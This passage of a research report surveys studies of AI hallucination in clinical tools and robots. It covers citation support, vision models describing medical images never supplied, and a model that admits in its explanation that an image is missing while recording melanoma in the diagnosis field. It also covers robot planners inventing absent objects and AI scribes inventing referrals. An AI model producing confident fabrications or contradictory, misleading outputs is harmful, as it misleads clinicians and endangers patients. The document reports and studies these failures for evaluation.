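| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. A busy reader might assume that it covered the timing too.

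The other 63% of Opus 5's claims were not necessarily hallucinated. Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections it had read, but it had quoted too little. Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had a genuine quotation, and the judge found only two that the quotation contradicted. Models more often overstated the strength of a recommendation, which Opus 5 did 40 times. Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and these were harder to support in full, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

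The judge's verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims, though both annotators had co-written the paper. The questions were also easy in one respect, because another model had written them from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained the answers. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told the models that quotations must support every point of a claim, most of them improved, but the gap remained.

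These are the most recent models in any of the tests described here, but the test measures whether a reader can verify an answer, not whether the answer is true. An accurately quoted claim can still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

### Why the percentages don't form a ranking

The headline figures measure different things, so they do not show that some systems are fifty times more reliable than others.

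| Test | What the percentage counts | Tries to mislead the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's planted details | Answers that accept a false detail | Yes | 50–82% |
| Kim and colleagues | Benchmark answers with a hallucination | In some tasks | Median 23% (general), 49% (medical) |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in a note with a hallucination | No | 1.47% |
| Vachhani and colleagues, literal rule | Claims in a note | No | 35.2% |
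| Vachhani and colleagues, inferences allowed | Claims in the same notes | No | 9.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claims without full support from a quotation | No | 22–87% |

A hallucination rate can be much higher when counted per note than per sentence. If each sentence in a 29-sentence note had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either number. Real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of notes affected without changing the rate per sentence.

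Every case in the Mount Sinai experiment contained a false detail, so its rates apply only to inputs that contain one. If 2% of a hospital's records contained a false detail, and a model accepted it 66% of the time, about 1.3% of the model's answers would repeat or elaborate on a false detail from the record. To estimate its own rate, a hospital would also need to know what share of its records contain false details, which the experiment did not measure.

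The first versions of these experiments used GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so their results can't be taken as error rates for the models that hospitals can buy at the end of 2026. The same type of error may persist even as the rate changes. In Zhang and colleagues' test, recent models almost never contradicted their source, but they still added details that their quotations did not support.

Even two tests with the same unit, prompts and models could give a misleading ranking if they treated all errors alike. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) make this point about orthodontics in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They gave five models 100 questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, so any substantive explanation of it had to be unsupported. They sorted the errors by what a clinician acting on them would do. An ordinary hallucination rate counts an invented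 reference and an invented treatment protocol equally, although the reference may only waste a dentist's time while the protocol could be used on a patient.

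## Controlled tests of invented findings in medical images

A model can answer a question about a scan correctly without using the scan. Researchers test for this by removing the image, or replacing it with another, and checking whether the answer changes. Many models confidently describe images they were never given and keep most of their test scores without any images. Several of these models do use the scans they receive, but they interpret them less accurately than radiologists do.

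### Answering from the words alone

A vision-language model's answer doesn't have to depend on the image. Training rewards a correct answer equally whether it came from the image or from the question's wording, so the model can learn to rely on whichever is easier. If the answer to 80% of the training questions about fluid around the lungs is "yes", a model that always says yes will be right on 80% of them. Associations of this kind also produced the non-existent sponge in the robot plan described earlier.

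*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example in which InternVL3-38B, an open model, was asked which structure a large, dark mass was growing from. The model answered "the pituitary gland" whether it received the related scan, an unrelated picture or a blank image. Because the question already mentioned the mass, the model only had to name a plausible place for one.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

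In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer as if they had seen an image when none was provided. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting as a mirage any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers asked about the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a full report on a non-existent chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality.

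Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests, raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Mirages were less common through the companies' chat products than through their programming interfaces for other software, but this difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

In another test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without attaching any, 200 times for each kind with different random seeds. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them overall. Frequent diagnoses included a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, melanoma and other cancers. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the test resembles a failed upload in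 hospital software. It does not show that the model is biased towards diagnosing disease when it reads a real scan.

### Later models and patient details

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) adapted that prompt for three later models, with 100 runs per condition. When the prompt gave no patient details, Claude Opus 4.7 never offered a diagnosis and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. GPT-5.4 invented one in 11% of runs about chest X-rays and 19% of runs about skin moles.

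When Vohra added the single sentence "I am a 65-year-old white man" to the prompt, Claude's response changed completely, and it diagnosed melanoma from the missing picture of a mole in 94 of 100 runs. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined to give a diagnosis every time. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type. For young Black patients' missing X-rays, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of runs. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans and melanoma in older white people, so the models may be repeating population statistics or biases in their training data. Vohra could not tell which, but neither would be evidence from a patient's scan.

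In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the separate diagnosis field. A doctor who read the explanation would notice the problem, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would record melanoma without the warning.

Vohra's required output format included a field for whether an image was present and allowed an empty diagnosis, which may have made it easier for models to decline. The low rates without patient details therefore do not prove that newer models are safer.

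Training can make models decline more often when an image is blank or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reduced mirage rates for such images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models. The trained models no longer described blank images, but they still sometimes answered when given the wrong scan of the correct type, and they declined to answer about some valid images. Other methods increase the image's influence on the answer as the model generates it.

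### What a score without images measures

Asadi and colleagues also tested how well models do on benchmarks when the images are missing. They define the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

A model that gets 48% right without images and 60% with them has a mirage score of 0.8. Four models tested on six benchmarks, three of them medical, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed.

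The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. A score of 48% without images would mean that the text contained many clues if each question had five options, since guessing would give 20%, but it would be no better than guessing if the questions were all yes-or-no. The mirage score would be 0.8 in both cases. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions in this test.

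Correcting for guessing can reverse the interpretation of a mirage score. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), the small model Qwen3-VL-2B scored 48.7% on medical questions with images and 32.9% without them, which gives a mirage score of 0.68. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model's advantage over chance fell by two-thirds, from 23.7 points with images to 7.9 without them. The paper reasonably takes this drop as evidence that the model uses the images.

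*Mirage* also reports that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Counts elsewhere in the paper contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, it answered 758 of 2,000 correctly (37.9%) without images and 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points.

In the same paper, researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 practice questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, the model outscored all the leading models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The comparison doesn't measure skill at reading X-rays, because the model had practised on this style of question and the radiologists had not. But it does show that a model can answer many of the questions from patterns in the text. *Polish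 Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that models beat chance on Polish medical exams even when they received only the answer options, without the question or the image.

### Finding the questions that need an image

Benchmark designers often look for questions with such clues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses some of those questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, telling it to guess lowered accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in five.

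They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if it had an image. They did not examine the model's internal workings, so this is a conjecture. The instruction to guess also asked for a reason, which may have affected the scores.

Their proposed way of cleaning a benchmark, B-Clean, avoids asking for a guess:

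1. Run every model in the comparison on the benchmark without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Test the models with images on the questions that remain.

This removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two. Luck accounts for part of the removal, because three models choosing at random among five options would eliminate about 49% of the questions from a benchmark that contained no clues. The remaining questions are also ones that these models had got wrong, so the new scores are useful only for comparing those models with one another, as Asadi and colleagues acknowledge.

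### Whether a model ignores a scan it receives

The ReXVQA result discredits the benchmark, but a model that can answer without an image may still use an image when given one. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, Asadi calls the models "very good at interpreting images". Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the result more broadly as a sign that something is deeply wrong.

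Results on the cleaned benchmarks partly support him. These benchmarks contain only questions the model had got wrong without images, so a model that ignored images and always repeated its earlier answers would score zero. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and 41.1% on the cleaned MedXpertQA. It scored only 15.4% on MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, so it either made little use of those images or could not interpret them.

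Replacing the image is a more direct test than removing it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) asked three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, 400 medical questions with the real image, with a blank one, and with a random one from the same benchmark. One version had no extra medical training, one was trained on medical text, and one was trained on medical images with text. They counted a visual claim when the model's reasoning described a visible feature that the question had not mentioned.

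Visual claims appeared in 68% to 74% of responses. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model made such a claim but gave the same answer when it received the wrong image. These made up 53% to 61% of the responses with visual claims.

In one case, the researchers paired a question about whether the liver was normal with a chest X-ray instead of the original abdominal CT scan. The version trained on images replied that a chest X-ray could not settle the question. The version trained on text said the same, but then described the liver's size and shape and called it normal.

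An unchanged answer can be correct, for example when the original scan and its replacement both show a normal liver. With only 100 questions per benchmark, some results may also be due to chance. On a set of pathology questions, the text-trained version scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

A follow-up by Zafar, Murali and colleagues, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), replaced images with very similar ones. The models' scores fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. Each replacement came with a different correct answer, but possibly to a different question, so the medical figure may understate how much the models used the images.

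Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, solved this problem by controlling what the replacement showed. They asked eight open systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, mostly about whether a particular finding was present. They then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, once with the same correct answer for that finding and once with the opposite answer. An ideal reader would keep all its correct answers after the first replacement and change them all after the second.

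| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed, same finding status | Correct answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

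LLaVA-Med always answered yes, regardless of the image. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either replacement, so they did not depend on the finding. The first three systems in the table used the X-ray, but they left about half of their originally correct answers unchanged when the finding was reversed.

A model's score without images can be misleading about whether it uses them. Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers when it received no image, yet its answers clearly followed the replacement X-rays. Gemma declined every question about a finding when it received no image. When given random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three models that used images said "no" whenever they answered these questions, so their accuracy depended only on how many questions had "no" as the correct answer.

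The systems that used the image were still inaccurate. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. When the finding was absent, the systems that used the image still said it was present in 40% to 49% of cases. Confidence did not indicate whether an answer depended on the relevant part of the scan. Gemma's average confidence was 98% for correct answers that changed when a black rectangle covered the marked finding, and almost 100% for correct answers that stayed the same.

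The rectangle test is hard to interpret without a human comparison, because some evidence lies outside the marked area and even an expert can reasonably keep the same answer. On the 100 cases in the balanced set where the finding was present, the three image-using models changed 21% to 28% of their correct answers when the rectangle covered the finding. The two radiologists changed 38% and 13% of theirs.

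### Signs of a mirage inside the model

In ordinary use, nobody replaces the scan to check an answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the internal calculations of two open models. They labelled an answer to a real image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image, and as not mirage-like if it responded that it needed an image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to use the numbers inside the model to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

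To keep the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers paired reworded versions of the same question about the same image, only one of which led to a mirage-like answer. Probes that read one layer's main activations were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, against 50% for chance. On all benchmarks combined, they scored 72% for one model and 61% for the other. A classifier given only the text of the answers scored 65% and 52%, respectively.

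Probes that compared the model's activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% on one benchmark. But the researchers defined the labels by comparing answers from those same two conditions, which may explain part of this success. The labels are also imperfect, because a real image may confirm the answer the model would have guessed without it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the second, it forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist. Removing clues from benchmark questions would address only the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the internal signals to see whether the answers changed.

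### Errors in whole reports

A model that drafts a radiology report has no question to guide what it mentions. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists rated each model's report and the hospital's original report without knowing the source.

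| Source of report | Contains a hallucination | Unacceptable, clinically significant error | Usable with at most minor edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 71.4% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% |

AIRead did better than the hospital's radiologists on the last two measures. The study's listed affiliations include Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The comparison also disadvantaged the radiologists, who wrote their reports during normal emergency work, partly during a doctors' strike that increased their workload. The judges may sometimes have guessed the source, because the radiologists' reports had a median length of 5 words and MedGemma's had a median of 275.

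The hallucination column uses an unusually narrow definition, counting only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a remark that someone had telephoned the doctor. When MedVersa reported a collapsed lung that the patient did not have, the study classified the error as a false finding, not a hallucination. Under this report's broader definition, it would be both.

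The study's comparison with same-day CT scans gives a better idea of how common false findings were. Among 221 patients whose CT showed no lung opacity (a hazy or solid patch), MedGemma's reports mentioned an opacity for 116, AIRead's for 65 and the radiologists' for 33. AIRead also found more of the real opacities, 78% compared with the radiologists' 61%. AIRead therefore had a hallucination rate of 0.3%, even though it reported an opacity for 29% of the patients whose CT showed none.

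Clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. The judges rated Lingshu's language good or excellent 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the radiologists' language, but Lingshu missed all nine collapsed lungs in the study.

As with the orthodontic answers, false findings vary in severity. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in reports with planted mistakes. The researchers had meant every mistake to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant. They marked more errors in abdominal reports than in chest reports (841 vs. 741), but fewer significant ones (198 vs. 262).

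## Robot experiments: false plans and varying actions

A robot can act on a hallucination before anyone has read it. In simulated tests, language models have planned chores using appliances that were not in the room, and robot arms have grasped at the spot where an object used to be. Many robots also move differently each time they face the same scene.

### Two designs and their errors

A language model may write a plan for separate controllers to carry out, such as "find the cup, pick it up, put it in the dishwasher". A vision-language-action model outputs the robot's movements directly.

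A robot's plan can include a dishwasher that the kitchen doesn't have. The robot can also start the next step too early, or stop too late, if its planning model misjudges when a step is complete. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a planning model identified when steps were complete, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Its average timing error was about one second, which could be long enough for a cup to overflow.

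A planner also needs a record of what it has already tried. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated competition in which a system using GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the history of its earlier steps, it succeeded in only two. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement.

A vision-language-action model can act without writing a plan, so its errors may appear only in its movements. It may reach for the wrong object, try to follow an impossible instruction, or make a movement that suits the scenes in its training data but not the current one.

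Some robots combine the two designs. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

### Plans for rooms that lack the right objects

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how often planners invent objects when an instruction does not fit the room. They took household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In the main tests, each model received a written list of the objects in the room and their possible states, such as on or off, and had to turn the instruction into formal goals, such as "soap inside washing machine". The models did not have to interpret images, so poor vision cannot explain their errors.

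The researchers created mismatches in four ways:

- They added an absent object to the instruction, for example by telling the robot not to bump into a printer.
- They removed an object that the task required.
- They renamed objects on the list, so that "washing machine" became "washer".
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated room.

This produced 2,574 altered prompts, which they gave to 12 models. For seven of the models, the table shows what percentage of the objects in their VirtualHome goals were not on the list.

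| Model | Original prompt | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Room replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
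| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, hallucination rose up to 40-fold. The detailed results include larger increases, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's 72-fold rise from 0.5% to 36.0%, but these ratios are large mainly because the original rates were close to zero. Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions almost spell out the goals, but replacing the room still raised Gemma's rate there from 0.9% to 73.1%.

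Two of the tests count some fairly harmless outputs as hallucinations. One counts a plan that uses "bucket" for an object listed as "pail", although the object is real. A controller that matches names exactly might fail to find the bucket, but it would not reach for something imaginary. Claude's highest rate came from this test. The other test counts the goal "do not touch the printer" when there is no printer, although no robot could violate it.

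The results for the replaced rooms are more worrying, because the right response was to return no plan. The researchers checked how often five of the larger models did this when their output contained no hallucination. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined or returned an empty plan in 74% of these cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66% and Mistral Large in 17%. When only one needed object was missing, the five models' rates ranged from 3% to 20%.

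The other outputs used objects that were in the room, but for the wrong purpose. When the instruction was to turn on a washing machine and the list contained only a bathroom and a shower, one model turned on the shower. Another model's output stated that there was no cat to pick up and changed the goal to picking up some clothes. *HEAL* does not count either plan as a hallucination because the shower and the clothes exist, so a low hallucination rate does not guarantee a sensible plan.

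Written reasoning reduced hallucinations in Kim and colleagues' medical tests, but it did not reliably help in the robot experiments. In their reasoning, two small models identified the washing machine as missing from the list, then included it anyway because the task implied it. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated less in replaced rooms with its reasoning mode off (18.4%) than on (36.0%). The researchers also gave three small models a list of the objects each had invented and asked for a new plan. In replaced rooms, the new plans still mentioned 25% to 42% of the missing objects the researchers checked for.

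No robot carried out any of these plans, even in simulation. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates do not describe current planners.

### Impossible instructions without a way to refuse

A planner can reply that an object it needs, such as a washing machine, is missing, but a vision-language-action model that outputs only movements can refuse only by holding still or moving away, unless its designers add a way to ask for help. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how eight such models respond to instructions that are impossible to carry out.

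The researchers wrote 1,413 impossible versions of instructions from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Some contradicted themselves, some named an absent object, some misdescribed how the objects were arranged, and some asked for something physically impossible. The scene stayed the same, so the robot could still perform the original task. The researchers compared each run with one in which the same model started from the same state but received the original instruction.

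The last column of the table covers cases where the model completed the task with the valid instruction but not with the impossible one. It shows how far the gripper moved towards the original target, as a percentage of the approach in the valid run.

| Model | Completed task, valid instruction | Completed original task, impossible instruction | Approach to target in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
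| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% |

In OpenVLA's failed runs, the arm still made, on average, more than two-thirds of its usual approach to the target. Hou and colleagues call this pattern failed persistence, meaning that the robot pursues the original task and fails rather than refusing it. OpenVLA looks the most cautious when only completed tasks are counted, because that measure does not separate failure from refusal. The failed runs varied widely, however, and some did depart from the original path.

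Performing the original task can be a reasonable response. If someone uses the wrong name for the only can on the table, a helpful person might still hand it over. But a person would usually mention the mistake, and these models had no way to do so. Contradictions also had little effect on the models. π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of runs with self-contradictory instructions, compared with 95.0% of the matching valid runs.

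A warning to check the instruction first did not reliably help. With the warning, π0-FAST completed the original task 21 percentage points less often when the instruction was impossible, but it also succeeded 39 points less often when the instruction was valid. Adding a refusal option can also cause errors. *VLN-NF* (2026), which tests robots searching for objects that may not exist, reports that a simple "not found" option can make them give up too early.

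### Why the same view can produce different movements

There may be several good ways to reach a cup, and the random starting noise in a flow-matching model such as π0.5 lets the model choose among them (Lee and Har, 2026, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*).

In practice, the software replaces the continuous process described earlier with a few steps. *ΔWAM* (2026) uses four:

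$$a_{j+1} = a_j + (\tau_{j+1}-\tau_j)\,U(a_j,\ \tau_j,\ \text{scene},\ \text{instruction}), \qquad j = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

Here $a_0$ is the random noise, $a_4$ is the finished sequence of movements, and $U$ is the trained network's output. The value $\tau$ falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished movement).

Suppose a gripper has to move past a cup, and half of the training demonstrations go 10 centimetres to the left of the cup and half go the same distance to the right. Only the sideways position matters here, measured in units of 10 centimetres with positive numbers to the right. If the network has learned these demonstrations perfectly and takes four equal steps, a starting value of 0.4 leads to the right-hand route and −0.4 to the left-hand one, and both are good movements.

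A starting value of 0.05 ends only 5 centimetres to the right, where a wide gripper could hit the cup, because four steps are too few to reach either route. About 4% of random draws are within 0.05 of zero. More steps would reduce this error but make the robot slower to respond.

Some robot models choose actions without drawing random numbers. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four models. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT chose their actions deterministically, while UniVLA sampled tokens at temperature 0.75 and π0.5 used flow matching. Even without random draws, a real robot's actions would vary because the objects, the lighting and the arm's starting position are never exactly the same between runs.

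### How four millimetres can decide a grasp

A small difference matters more once the robot touches something. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, π0.5 executed five actions before using a new camera image. Imagine two runs of such a model, both told to pick up a mug:

1. The first image is the same in both runs, but the starting noise differs. The second run's gripper heads 4 millimetres further left.
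2. After five actions, the camera shows the gripper in slightly different positions. The mug has not moved, so the model can still correct the difference.
3. In the first run, both fingers meet the mug together and hold it. In the second, one finger catches the handle and turns the mug.
4. The next images now show different scenes. The first run lifts a mug held around its middle, while the second has to grasp a rotated one, perhaps at an angle that was rare in training.
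5. The second grip is weaker, and the mug slips and falls on its side. Every later image in that run shows a fallen mug.

The second run does not necessarily contain a hallucination, because each movement may have been reasonable given the image the model received. If the arm then carried its empty gripper to the shelf and opened it, the model would be acting as if the gripper held the mug, which is a failure of grounding.

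Lin and colleagues measured the distance between the gripper paths of two different models attempting the same task from the same start. The median distance was 1.2 centimetres when both models succeeded and 3.8 centimetres when only one did. The gap was smaller but still present when they compared only the first part of each run, which fits the idea that paths begin to separate before a task fails. The comparison does not measure non-determinism, because each model attempted each set-up only once.

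### Moving the camera, the objects or the words

Scores on LIBERO are often above 90%, but its test tasks are almost copies of the training tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of the set-up at a time and retested ten models. The first three rows of the table come from their study, and the π0.5 row comes from *ΔWAM*, which used the same test a year later. All figures are success rates in percent.

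| Model | Original | Camera changed | Arm starts in a different pose | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have similar original scores, but π0 is far more sensitive to the camera. A hospital or factory could not learn this from the original scores, although a cleaner might easily knock a camera out of position.

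Newer models are more robust. The model introduced in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 87.8% of the altered tasks overall. But *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a version of the model ABot-M0 fell from 96.8% on the original tasks to 80.0% on the altered ones, and to only 60.8% when the arm started in a different pose.

The figures also depend on who runs the test. *ΔWAM* lists two results for π0 with a changed camera: 13.8% from earlier work and 61.0% from a rerun, although the original scores were close, at 94.2% and 91.3%. With a gap this large, a buyer needs results for the exact version and software on offer.

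High scores with reworded instructions can be misleading, because a model that ignores instructions is unaffected by their wording. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

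Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found that a robot's movements, like the mirages in medical imaging, depended more on what was usual in training than on the actual scene. They told the robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then removed the bottle. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed on nothing. When a can of soup stood there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When the instruction was "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before.

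Moving the objects further from their usual places reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero. π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs on one group of tasks. Lee and Har, who used the same benchmark to test a failure detector, measured success rates of 21% to 44% for π0.5 on three groups of tasks with moved objects.

These tests show that a high score can come largely from memorised movements. The models had trained on a narrow set of LIBERO tasks, so the finding may not apply to all vision-language-action models. Fei and colleagues found that more varied training and a camera on the robot's wrist generally made models more robust.

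### Results from late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced in November 2026 that Apptronik's Apollo 2, a humanoid robot using Google DeepMind's models, had picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The robot took metal brackets from bulk containers and placed them in production order at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. One model tracked the overall job while another controlled the arms and hands. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the test lasted.

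The 96% success rate applies to one repetitive task, and the same movement model was less reliable at some other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Progress was fast, since the previous model's rates for these jobs were 0%, 29% and 0%.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in which general-purpose language models operate a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in rooms where they have not practised. In the simulated competition that 新智元 describes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall among four general-purpose models, at 76.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 76.0%. The four were better than models built for robots at following instructions and judging space, but one of the robot models beat them all at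 complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring.

The competition scores and the 96% are not comparable, because the competition covered many kinds of task in simulation and the factory test covered one job on a real production line. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Most of the real-robot tasks it tracks remain unsolved.

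### What a success rate leaves out

Simulators let researchers run thousands of repeatable tests and remove a bottle or move a camera without risk. But they only approximate friction, soft materials and contact forces, which often determine whether a grasp holds. Most of these tests also include no people who might walk into the robot's path. A simulator has the exact position of every object and can detect when a task is complete, whereas a real robot has to infer this from its sensors.

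A robot can fail a task without hallucinating. It may identify the right mug and plan a sensible grasp, then lose its grip. A failure can also be harmless. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, every failed run had simply reached the limit of 240 actions. An arm that stops short of a mug and an arm that knocks it onto someone's foot would each count as one failure.

A successful run can also be unsafe. An arm may strike a glass while delivering the mug, and a test that checks only the mug's final position would miss the collision. To assess safety, researchers would also have to record collisions, contact forces, dropped objects and how close the robot came to people.

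## Studies of clinical products in use, and of the people who check them

Hospitals buy finished products and rely on clinicians to correct the drafts these products generate. Studies of these products have found invented, wrong and missing facts. Most of the studies don't provide a reliable error rate, because they used a tiny sample or had another AI model judge the output. Clinicians who review the drafts remove some errors, but in one trial they caught most errors of one kind and missed most of another.

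### Ontario's test of 20 AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose the AI scribes it approved for doctors and other health workers. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then assessed the notes that the systems produced. All 20 systems that won approval had made errors:

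- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
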